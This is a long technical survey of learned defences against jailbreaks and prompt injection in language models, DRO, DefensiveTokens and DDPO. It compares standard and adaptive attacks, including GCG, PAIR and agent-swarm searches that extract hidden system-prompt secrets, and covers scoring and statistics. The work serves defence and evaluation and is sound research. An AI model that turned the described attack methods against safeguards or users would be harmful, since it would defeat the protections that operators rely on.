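Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) is the method closest to text, since it starts from a written safety prompt and adjusts that prompt's embeddings. Zheng, Yin and colleagues designed it after studying why written safety prompts work (*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, 2024). They considered two explanations. Models might need the prompt's help to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or they might already be able to tell, and the prompt makes them refuse more often.

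GPT-3.5 wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions for the experiment, in pairs that share a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The questions had the same form and similar lengths, so any difference in how a model processed them would probably reflect their harmfulness. Eight open chat models received each question once with no safety prompt and once with each of three written ones.

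A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Zheng and colleagues recorded the hidden state of the last input token at the final layer, from which the model computes the first token of its reply. They plotted these states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

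A straight line separated most harmful questions from harmless ones even without a safety prompt, and adding a prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. All three prompts moved both harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, generally towards the region where the model refused more often. Llama-2 refused 4% of the harmless questions at least once in 20 attempts without a safety prompt, and 21% with its developers' official safety prompt.

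Zheng and colleagues concluded that safety prompts make models more likely to refuse but don't clearly help them recognise harm. The evidence on recognition is limited because the two plotted directions account for only 23% to 55% of the variation, depending on the model. Plots of the next four directions also showed no improvement, but all the questions were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so a safety prompt might still help a model recognise a disguised request.

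### Training a prompt along the refusal direction

DRO uses this analysis to train the vectors in three steps:

1. It reduces each hidden state *x* to its position along the top four principal components, written g(x).
2. It fits a formula that predicts from these four numbers how often the model refuses: refusal score = w · g(x) + b. The vector *w* is the estimated refusal direction, because moving a hidden state along it raises the predicted chance of refusal.
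3. It adjusts the embeddings of the written prompt so that the refusal score rises for harmful questions and falls for harmless ones.

If Δ is the change in a question's refusal score since the start of training, the loss is

−log σ(Δ) for a harmful question

−log(1 − σ(Δ)) for a harmless question

where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). At the start Δ is 0, and every question has a loss of 0.69. A rise of 2 reduces the loss to 0.13 for a harmful question but increases it to 2.13 for a harmless one. Vectors that raised every score by 2 would therefore have an average loss of 1.13, which is worse than the written prompt they started from.

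The loss has two other terms. One has the same form and helps keep harmful and harmless questions distinguishable. The other penalises changes to the hidden state outside the four components, since training on four numbers alone could damage the rest. Without this penalty, the average win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. Without the refusal term, the vectors protected about as well as the written prompt. Removing the term that helps distinguish the questions made little difference.

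The 200 questions were enough to train the vectors. The loss needs no sample replies because it depends on one hidden state per question.

The table shows averages over the eight models when training started from Llama-2's official safety prompt. MaliciousInstruct is a set of 100 harmful questions. The third row shows results for ordinary prompt tuning, which trains the vectors to make good sample replies more likely and bad ones less likely.

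| Defence | Harmful compliance: MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench | AdvBench with GCG attack | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 49.4% | 54.1% | 65.9% |
| Written safety prompt | 9.8% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 5.0% | 6.8% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
| DRO | 1.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 63.5% |

DRO also reduced refusals on a new set of harmless questions from 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0%. The effect on usefulness is less certain. The win rate was one point higher than with the written prompt but below that of the undefended models. When training started from the other two written prompts, DRO lowered the win rate by 1.2 and 3.0 points. The GCG test used strings made for Llama-2, so it doesn't show how well the vectors resist an attacker who knows about them.

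Obidov and colleagues later found much weaker protection. Both teams tested OpenChat-3.5-1210. With DRO, Zheng and colleagues saw GCG's success rate fall from 67% to 4%, while Obidov and colleagues saw it fall only from 69% to 58%, and even plain harmful requests succeeded 24% of the time. The teams used different requests, which may explain part of the gap. But in Zheng and colleagues' test, the written prompt alone had reduced GCG's success rate to 2%, and it would be odd if training that starts from such a prompt made the protection so much worse. Obidov and colleagues don't describe how they trained the DRO vectors, so the gap may come from their implementation.

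### DefensiveTokens

DefensiveTokens move further from text because their vectors start as random numbers. Chen and colleagues designed them only for prompt injection, where the model should still do the user's task, so the training targets are whole replies. For an input *x*, a target reply *y* and vectors *t* placed before the input, the loss is

L(t) = −log p(y | t, x)

The training data come from a cleaned version of Alpaca with about 51,000 tasks. Chen and colleagues prepare the data as follows:

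1. The undefended model answers every task, with no injections present.
2. Half the tasks stay as they are. The other half get an injection in one of two styles, used equally often.
3. The model's original answer remains the target for every task, including the attacked ones.

If a task is to correct a paragraph's grammar, the training target is the model's own corrected paragraph, whether or not the text contains a hidden instruction. The half of the training examples with injections trains the model to ignore them, and the other half preserves its ordinary answers. Targets from another source would also train the vectors to imitate that source's style, which could make the answers worse.

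Chen and colleagues trained five vectors for each of four open models and compared the results with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The fine-tuning method StruQ uses the same loss and data as the vectors. It can train all the weights or, with a technique called LoRA, a small set of added ones. SecAlign also trains the model to avoid the reply that obeys the injection. The table averages the results over the four models. TaskTracker has about 31,000 injections at varied positions in the data, and InjecAgent tests whether an injection can make a model call a harmful software tool.

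| Defence | Attack success: AlpacaFarm | SEP | TaskTracker | InjecAgent | SEP win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.6% | 79.6% | 27.0% | 26.6% | 52.3% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.7% | 4.3% | 0.24% | 5.2% | 51.1% |
| StruQ with LoRA | 0.7% | 4.6% | 0.24% | 1.5% | 49.6% |
| StruQ, all weights | 0% | 1.2% | 0.20% | 0.6% | 46.5% |
| SecAlign with LoRA | 0.6% | 14.0% | 0.51% | 2.0% | 48.7% |

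On TaskTracker, about 20,000 trained numbers did nearly as well as retraining a whole model, and they preserved slightly more usefulness on SEP. DefensiveTokens did worst on InjecAgent, largely because of Qwen2.5-7B, where 15.8% of attacks still succeeded, down from 23.5% with no defence. On that model, a hand-written sentence repeating the user's task after the data cut the rate to 11.7%. The training data contain ordinary writing and question-answering tasks, which may not have trained the vectors well enough for tool use.

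### Number, starting values and position

The number of vectors a model needs varies. The table shows attack success on AlpacaFarm.

| Model | No vectors | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.6% | 70.2% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | 38.9% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

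One vector was enough for the two Llama models but not for Falcon or Qwen. With 20 vectors instead of five, the win rate fell by about one point on Falcon and two on Qwen. Training 20 vectors also required a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times as high. At the lower rate, 7.7% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded with 20 vectors, compared with none at the higher rate. A team that changes the number of vectors should therefore tune the learning rate again.

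Starting the vectors from random values worked better than starting them from text embeddings. When the 20 vectors started from the embeddings of a written instruction, they blocked every attack on Llama-3.1-8B, but the win rate was 25.7%, compared with 29.0% from a random start. With a single vector, the attack success rate was 7.7% when starting from the embedding of a space and 0.5% from a random start.

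Chen and colleagues suggest that random vectors do better because they are larger, so training can explore a wider range of values. The absolute values in one of their random starting vectors add up to about 3,270 on average, nearly 100 times the total for an ordinary token. Enlarging the word embeddings before training would test this, but Chen and colleagues don't report trying it. DRO does start from words, but its starting prompts already gave substantial protection. Hand-written instructions did much less against prompt injection in Chen and colleagues' tests.

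The position of the vectors had the largest effect on usefulness. Five vectors at the end of the input blocked every attack but made the model much less useful (see the first section). Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with one vector and with 20. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rates were 10.7% and 14.6% respectively, compared with 28% to 29% for vectors at the start. The model may have resisted some attacks only because it no longer followed any instruction well.

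They hypothesise that vectors at the start have more control over the output because they "attend to all following tokens". This reverses the dependence, since these models process each token using the tokens before it. But vectors at the start can still affect how the model processes the user's task, the data and the reply, while vectors at the end can affect only the reply.

This doesn't explain why the learned sentence in Defensive Prompt Patch did better as a suffix. That sentence defends against jailbreaks, and when placed at the end, it can influence the reply after the model has processed the whole attack. It also consists of ordinary words, whereas a very large vector just before the reply may disrupt the model's normal processing. Testing a sentence and a set of vectors in both positions, on one model and against one threat, would help distinguish these explanations.

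### Independent tests of DefensiveTokens

Later tests by others were less favourable. In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) tested DefensiveTokens on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 805 everyday tasks that Chen and colleagues used to measure usefulness. A judge compared the defended model's answers directly with the undefended model's, so a score of 50% would mean no difference. The defended model scored 39.6% (95% confidence interval 37.0% to 42.1%).

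Chen and colleagues had found only a small drop, from 29.1% to 28.5%, when they compared each version with a GPT-4 model, which usually beat both. If the original answer would have lost to GPT-4 anyway, a weaker answer doesn't change the result, so comparing the two versions directly can reveal losses that this test misses.

Penman also tested whether the model still answered an extra question when it came from the user rather than the data. The undefended model did so in 91.3% of cases, and the model with DefensiveTokens in 55.3%. The training data may explain the drop, because each attacked example trains the vectors to make the model skip an added instruction, and the ordinary tasks may contain too few genuine second requests to counteract this. Penman found that models fine-tuned to ignore injections also skipped the user's extra question.

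The protection was substantial but uneven. On PIArena, a benchmark with realistic injections in retrieved passages, attack success fell from 59.0% to 3.0% in one part and from 95.0% to 17.5% in another. On Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks written by players of an online game, it fell from 68.9% to 36.5%. Penman was promoting a competing defence, and several of these tests used only a few hundred examples.

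In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026), Gudiño-Rosero applied the method to a new task, in which a model reads several people's opinions on a policy question and writes a statement of their shared view. The attacker replaces one opinion with an injection meant to push the statement for or against the policy. Gudiño-Rosero trained 20 vectors for a version of Llama-3.1-8B already fine-tuned to resist these attacks.

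Without a defence, injections changed the statement's position in 57.9% of cases. The fine-tuned model with DefensiveTokens reduced this to 46–47%, about the same as with an improved version of SecAlign. Combining an injection detector, structured summaries of each opinion and further training reduced it to 20.2%. The thesis gives no result for the fine-tuned model without the vectors, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

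The task is also harder than ignoring a stray command, because the model has to let the opinions influence the statement while resisting the injections, some of which were arguments based on false authority or misleading statistics. Gudiño-Rosero may also have weakened the defence by training the vectors on the model at 16-bit precision but testing them on a compressed 4-bit version, whose calculations differ slightly.

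### A new vector for every input

DRO and DefensiveTokens each add a fixed set of vectors to every input. Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization (DDPO), which Obidov and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, produces a new vector for each prompt and inserts it partway through the model.

First, the developer chooses a layer. The model reads a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and the developer records the hidden state of each prompt's last token after every layer. The developer then calculates the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. DDPO uses the layer with the lowest average, which was between 62% and 81% of the way through the five models tested.

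This rule may not find the best layer, because it ignores how much prompts of the same kind differ from one another. If harmless prompts are as dissimilar to each other as they are to harmful ones, a low average doesn't mean the two groups are easy to tell apart. Obidov and colleagues report no results for other layers.

When a prompt arrives, the defence works in four steps:

1. The software adds an empty position after the prompt, which the early layers ignore.
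2. At the chosen layer, a small neural network reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token and produces one vector.
3. The vector fills the empty position, and the remaining layers process it with the rest of the prompt.
4. The model uses the same vector for the whole reply, so the small network runs only once.

Training changes only the small network. The training loss is a weighted sum of the negative log probability of a fixed refusal for harmful prompts and that of a helpful reply for harmless ones. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the network has about 4.2 million weights, roughly 200 times as many trained numbers as five DefensiveTokens.

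Obidov and colleagues trained the network on 50 examples of GCG and hand-written jailbreaks and tested it on nine types of attack. They also trained a single fixed vector for the same layer, to see whether producing a new vector for each prompt mattered. The table shows average attack success and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered properly.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | DRO | Fixed vector | DDPO | Harmless requests answered: no defence | DRO | Fixed vector | DDPO |
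| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 69.4% | 76.2% | 70.0% | 93.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 0.7% | 90.9% | 85.4% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 40.1% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 91.5% | 95.4% | 86.8% | 94.6% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.2% | 62.9% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

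DDPO did well even on DeepSeek and OpenChat, where RPO and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) barely helped. It also had little effect on general knowledge, lowering MMLU scores by at most 1.9 points, while DRO lowered them by 9.5 to 20.8 points. On Llama-3-8B, plain harmful requests succeeded slightly more often with DDPO (2.6%) than without it (1.3%), but the difference was only a few replies.

Seven of the nine attack types were absent from training. Five of those seven produce strings of tokens by methods related to GCG, so they may have resembled the attacks used in training. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, is a stronger test of whether the defence works against new attacks. It succeeded at most 4.4% of the time on any model defended with DDPO, compared with 97% on undefended OpenChat.

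The fixed vector made three of the five models easier to attack, so much of DDPO's protection seems to come from the small network responding differently to each prompt. Using five or ten vectors per prompt instead of one did not consistently help. The network may work partly as a classifier that detects harmful prompts and triggers a refusal. To test this, researchers could train a classifier on the same hidden state and have it return a standard refusal whenever it detects harm. If that worked as well as DDPO, the inserted vector would add little.

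### Is this still a prompt defence?

Obidov and colleagues call DDPO a form of prompt optimisation. The name is defensible because the model's own weights stay fixed, and the new vector occupies an extra position that later layers process much as they would a token. Earlier work on "deep prompt tuning" also used the word "prompt" for vectors inserted at intermediate layers.

DDPO is better described as an addition to the model than as a prompt-level defence, because it leaves the model's input unchanged. It passes the model's internal state at one layer through a separate network with millions of weights, and changes the computation from that layer on. DRO and DefensiveTokens are still prompt-level defences because their vectors enter where word embeddings would.

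Penman's own method uses small networks at nearly every layer to edit the hidden states of text that the operator has marked as untrusted. It adds no new token positions, so it is even less like a prompt.

### Who can deploy the vectors

These differences determine who can use each defence.

| Method | What the operator adds | Who can deploy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRO | Vectors before the input | Anyone running the model, or a customer whose provider accepts vectors |
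| DefensiveTokens | Vectors before the input, or special tokens added to the vocabulary | Anyone running the model, or a customer whose provider supplies the tokens |
| DDPO | A small network and a vector inside the model | Whoever runs the model and can change how it processes requests |

A customer with text-only access could not get the benefit of the learned vectors by turning them back into words. For DRO, the closest words are almost always those of the original written prompt, so the customer would lose whatever the training had added.

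Chen and colleagues' proposal depends on providers releasing the vectors, and it is unclear whether any had done so by late 2026. The API documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, described in an earlier section, listed no field for vectors. According to Penman, DefensiveTokens were available only for Llama models. The 2026 tests by Penman and Gudiño-Rosero both used open models that the researchers could run themselves. A provider could add such vectors to every request without telling its customers, and outsiders would have no simple way to find out.

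DDPO needs a change to the software that runs the model, but this may not be a serious obstacle. Penman ran the competing method through the plug-in system of the server program vLLM, without modifying vLLM itself. Marking all the untrusted text delayed the first token of the reply by 5 milliseconds for a 512-token prompt and by 21 milliseconds for a 6,144-token one. A DDPO plug-in would need different code, but it would run its small network only once per prompt.

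In all three methods, the vectors or the small network fit one set of weights, so the operator will probably have to retrain and retest the defence when the model changes. A provider that replaces its models every few months would have to repeat this work for each release, while a customer with a written prompt could at least try the same text on the new model straight away.

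## Testing against attackers who know the defence

Most of the attack success rates given so far come from standard tests, in which researchers prepare the attacks without considering the defence. These tests measure protection against attacks already in circulation. In an adaptive attack, researchers act as a determined attacker would, by studying the defence or practising on the defended model.

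### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) compared the two kinds of test using the deliberately simple rule that the model must never write the word "purple". A program can check this perfectly, so disagreements about what counts as harmful can't affect the result.

The researchers fine-tuned three open models to avoid the word "purple", using questions that invite it, such as what colour red and blue make. On 285 new questions, the models never used the word. When the researchers added strings found with GCG, the models used it at least 96.5% of the time. After further training on ten such strings, the models resisted every new string that had been made for their earlier versions, but strings made for the retrained versions succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time.

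The extra training made attacks require more computation. For one model, the attack string had to grow from 100 tokens to 300, and the search from 500 steps to 2,300.

Kim and colleagues also tried a prompt-level defence, which showed the model four example exchanges where it declined to answer. On Vicuna, this stopped all the existing attack strings. But when they repeated the search with the examples in place, 93% of attacks succeeded, so the result on old strings was a poor guide to how the defence would handle new ones. The exact rates may not carry over to real harms, since nobody had trained these models to avoid "purple" before the experiment.

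### What to settle before the test

A team testing a learned component can follow six steps:

1. Fix the threat model: who the attacker is, what they are trying to achieve and where they can place text.
2. State what the attacker knows, what they can see and how many attempts they get.
3. Attack the model with the defence in place.
4. Choose a rule for deciding which attacks succeeded, and have people check a sample of the verdicts.
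5. Measure usefulness and refusals of harmless requests on the same build, meaning the same model version, component, system prompt and settings.
6. Report the number of attempts and the uncertainty along with the percentage.

An attacker's knowledge of a defence is separate from their access to the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) follow the usual convention in computer security by assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. They then grade attackers by whether an attacker can see the model's weights, its output scores or only its replies. Much the same kinds of access limit a defender's search.

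Chen and colleagues assume an even better-informed attacker, who knows the user's instruction, the prompt format and the DefensiveTokens themselves but cannot change them. Many real attackers know less, because someone who hides text in a web page seldom knows exactly what a user will ask.

The number of attempts can change the reported success rate more than the defence does. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 78% for 150 attempts and 96% for 320. After 320 attempts on each task, one team might report the share of attempts that succeeded, about 1%, while another might report the share of tasks on which any attempt succeeded, about 96%.

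### Standard and adaptive results

The table compares attack success rates in standard and adaptive tests. The jailbreak results come from Xiong and colleagues. The prompt-injection results come from Chen and colleagues for the four open models, and from Nasr and colleagues for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

| Model and threat | Defence | Standard | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, jailbreaks | Defensive Prompt Patch | 3.8% | 15.9% |
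| | Self-Reminder | 6.3% | 24.1% |
| | Goal Prioritization | 10.0% | 34.6% |
| | RPO | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, jailbreaks | Defensive Prompt Patch | 2.0% | 46.9% |
| | Goal Prioritization | 22.2% | 62.7% |
| | Self-Reminder | 48.2% | 79.6% |
| Average of four open models, injections | None | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| | Hand-written reminder | 58.5% | 97.9% |
| | TextGrad prompt | 52.7% | 69.5% |
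| | DefensiveTokens | 1.7% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, injections | None | 30% | 100% |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini, injections | None | 0% | 75% |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% |

Xiong and colleagues used different attacks in their two tests, so part of each increase could come from the change of attacks. On Llama-2, the adaptive test left out Base64, PAIR and TAP and added an attack that varies the model's sampling settings. For the attacks that appear in both tests, the average attack success rate against Defensive Prompt Patch rises from 4.7% to 13.0% on Llama-2 and from 2.4% to 50.7% on Mistral. The change of attacks therefore doesn't explain the large increase on Mistral. That increase comes mostly from PAIR and TAP, which each succeeded about 84% of the time and need only the model's written replies.

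RPO did worst on Llama-2, where adaptive GCG succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 55% for GCG against the same model with no defence. RPO's suffix may have made the attacker's search easier, or the two searches may have differed in some other way.

Two other results for RPO suggest that the adaptive attacks were weaker than they could have been. ICA's success rate fell from 42% in the standard test to 36% in the adaptive one, and AutoDAN's fell from 28% to 17%. An attacker who knows the defence can still reuse the prompts from the standard test, so the highest success rate they could achieve can't be lower than the standard one. The adaptive figures are best read as minimum estimates of what a capable attacker could achieve.

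The adaptive test also changes which learned suffix looks best. Of the three that Xiong and colleagues found for Llama-2, the "stay alert" suffix had the lowest average attack success rate in the standard test (2.5%) but the highest in the adaptive test (23.9%).

DefensiveTokens roughly halved the success rate of GCG, but protection varied between models, with 24.6% of attacks succeeding on Llama-3.1-8B and 73.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning did better on average. GCG succeeded in 28.8% of attacks against StruQ with all weights trained and 37.4% against SecAlign. GCG needs gradients, which anyone can compute for these models because their weights are public.

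PAIR had a success rate of about 30% against Kaneko and colleagues' continually trained rewriter. This result is also partly adaptive, because PAIR adjusted its prompts in response to the defended model.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

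Three of the 12 were prompt-level defences: RPO and two hand-written methods, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data.

An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against RPO 98% of the time on HarmBench, and a gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time. The attacking model's training used the probability of the harmful reply, which text-only access doesn't provide. These results therefore don't show how well RPO would work against an attacker who sees only replies.

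Attackers needed only the system's replies to break the hand-written defences. A language model proposed an injection, read the reply and tried again, up to 800 times per task. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses software tools such as email and calendars. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the typical successful search took 14 attempts with either defence, about the same as with none, so limiting each attacker to a few dozen attempts would not have helped much.

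*The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that the prompting defences did not make models more robust. This fits the Gemini results but not all of those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. That difference is too large to be explained by the choice of about 80 tasks. Nasr and colleagues believe that attacks with a larger budget would also often succeed against GPT-5 Mini. That may be true, but Spotlighting still made the attack harder within the budget they used.

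They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, and each challenge was beaten by at least one person. The organisers hadn't told participants that a defence might be present, so these results may understate what informed attackers could do. On 29 tasks that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while the participants together succeeded on all 29.

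Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote both *The Attacker Moves Second* and the paper on StruQ, a defence that failed in every case the attack team tried. He and Nicholas Carlini, who was also on that team, co-wrote the DefensiveTokens paper too. This overlap may help explain why the DefensiveTokens paper includes a test against an attacker with full knowledge of the vectors.

Other papers report similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight injection defences tested. *PIArena* (2026) reports that an attack that revises its approach using feedback from the defence did much better than fixed attacks against nearly all the defences the paper covers.

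### Tests on newer models

The models companies used in late 2026 resist many older attacks without an added prompt. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues asked whether this meant developers had solved prompt injection. They wrote 100 tasks in which an injection is meant to make the model call an unrelated but harmless tool, and gave a group of cooperating AI agents up to 320 attempts at each task.

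With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded was:

| Defended model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

None of these models had a learned prompt defence, and the team switched off the Google protections that run outside the Gemini models themselves, so the results are a baseline that such a defence would need to improve on. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have public weights, so outsiders could train a defensive token string or vectors for them. These models were also among the easiest to attack, so a defence would have more room to help.

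Testing with a weak attacking model can also understate a defended model's vulnerability. Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, but a stronger attacker had a 13% success rate. Letting Gemini 3.8 Flash see Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 8%.

The harmless goals make these rates hard to apply to real attacks. A model might call an irrelevant tool but refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test resistance to injected instructions separately from knowledge of what is dangerous. They also point out that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful action.

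A short evaluation of a hand-written prompt can miss failures that a longer one would find. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the model's safety filters. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round. It did not extract all three secrets from any of the four hand-written defences in the first 25 rounds, but it later did so from all four. A plain instruction never to reveal credentials failed in round 49, and the most durable defence, which placed security rules at both ends of the prompt, failed in round 277.

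Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such systems and so benefits from evidence that prompts are not enough. Each figure records a single breakthrough, so the four prompts could rank differently in another run. But the general pattern agrees with Nasr and colleagues' results.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Keyword scoring, the phrase matching that Xiong and colleagues used, is the cheapest way to score a jailbreak test. It counts an attack as a failure if the reply contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry", whereas a judge model or a human rater considers the whole reply. Keyword scoring can be wrong in both directions:

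| Reply to a harmful request | Keyword scoring | Careful human rater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses with a phrase on the list | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Refuses in other words | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
| Apologises, then gives the harmful answer | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
| Writes nonsense | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |

The third row matters for Defensive Prompt Patch. The sentence that Xiong and colleagues learned for Mistral reads, "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." The scoring program treats "I'm sorry" as a sign of refusal, so if Mistral apologised and then complied, the program would record a failed attack. Their phrase list for AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP also includes "never", "illegal" and "is not", any of which could appear in a harmful answer.

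The scoring method can't explain all of the protection, because Li and colleagues used a judge model when they tested the same sentence on Vicuna, and the AutoDAN attack succeeded only 0.5% of the time. It would still be worth having a judge model or a person rescore the Mistral replies.

The scoring formula in the appendix to the Defensive Prompt Patch preprint is also almost certainly printed the wrong way round. It counts a reply as jailbroken if the reply contains any phrase from a list that consists mostly of refusals. Taken literally, the results would mean that undefended Mistral refused 98.5% of attacks and that the defence cut refusals to 2%, which contradicts the rest of the paper. The formula would need to be reversed before reuse.

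Judge models also make mistakes. When Kim and colleagues ran HarmBench's classifier for harmful replies on answers from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, it rejected 64.3% of them. Adaptive attacks make such errors more serious, because a search for a high score may find text that fools the judge instead of the defended model. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but revealed little about the defence. The team therefore checked all its reported attacks by hand.

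For attacks on tool use, a program can check what the model did. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model called the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details. This avoids a judge's errors but misses partial successes, such as an email sent to the attacker with slightly different wording.

A defence can also score well simply because it uses the same rule as the test. Deep and colleagues tested a filter outside the model that blocks replies containing pieces of the system prompt, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But their scoring program also looked for exact pieces of the system prompt, so both would miss a secret that the model spelled backwards or encoded. In Jawad and Brunel's tests, GPT-5-mini rarely repeated its system prompt word for word but often paraphrased it, so this kind of filter and test could miss many leaks.

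### Usefulness on the same build

A defence can do well on an adaptive test even if it makes the model much less useful. On Llama-3-8B, adaptive GCG succeeded less often against the TextGrad prompt (31.6%) than against DefensiveTokens (37.5%), but the TextGrad prompt had made the model nearly useless on SEP.

A defence's effect on usefulness also depends on the model. With Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as without it, but Llama-3.3-70B's completion rate fell from 57% to 39%.

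Each set of figures therefore has to come from one version of a defence. Among the three Llama-2 suffixes, the best standard attack result was 2.5% and the best win rate was 83.0%, but quoting these together would wrongly imply that one suffix achieved both. The same mistake is easy to make with learned vectors, because each training run produces a different set.

The harmless requests should include the product's ordinary tasks and some requests that sound alarming, such as the one in Obidov and colleagues' set about a student who "bombed" a test. For a defence against injection, the team should check that the model still follows a second request when it comes from the user, since Penman found that DefensiveTokens made this much less reliable.

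### How much a low rate can tell

Suppose 4 of 100 attacks succeed, as happened with standard GCG against Defensive Prompt Patch on Llama-2. The observed rate is 4%, but another 100 requests of the same kind could easily give 2% or 8%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. The Wilson method suits small percentages:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

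Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 100, this becomes

(0.0592 ± 0.0429) / 1.0384

which gives a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The same calculation for Goal Prioritization, which let 2 of the 100 attacks through, gives 0.6% to 7.0%. The ranges overlap so much that this test can't show which defence is better. By contrast, the 92 successes in 100 against RPO give a range of 85% to 96%, which leaves no doubt that the defence failed.

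Even if none of 100 attempts succeeds, the upper end of the interval is 3.7%. A team would need about 1,500 attempts to measure a rate near 4% to within one percentage point.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the defence will face. A hundred requests wrapped in one jailbreak template are not independent, because a flaw in the template affects them all. Adaptive searches also involve chance, and Nasr and colleagues found results varied a lot from run to run. A team should repeat the whole search several times and report each result. It should also keep the most successful attacks and retry them whenever the model or the component changes.

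## Inspecting what was learned

Attack tests measure how well a component works, but a team may also want to know why it works and what else it might do. A component is easiest to inspect when it is a sentence that anyone can read.

### Two learned sentences

The best sentences that Xiong and colleagues found for Llama-2 and Mistral with Defensive Prompt Patch are both in English. The Llama-2 sentence is a request for "a thorough response to the former user's question". The Mistral sentence is an instruction to begin with "I'm sorry" if a query "relates to defective components".

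Nothing in the Llama-2 sentence would lead a reader to expect more refusals. The simplest way to test whether its wording matters is to replace it with a neutral sentence of equal length, such as "The museum near the old harbour opens early on Sundays." If that blocked about as many attacks, the protection would come from having almost any text between the attack and the reply. Testing several neutral sentences, matched in length by tokens as well as words, would reduce the risk of being misled by one that has an effect of its own.

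The search may explain the odd wording. Another of the Llama-2 suffixes instructs the model to ignore harmful instructions and otherwise to give "a thorough and precise answer". The hand-written Goal Prioritization prompt similarly calls for a refusal of unsafe queries and "a thorough and precise response" to the rest. Because the search exchanges pieces of text between candidates, the winning sentence could be the second half of an instruction whose first half, about safety, was lost during the search. This is a guess, but a saved record of the candidates from each round would confirm it or rule it out.

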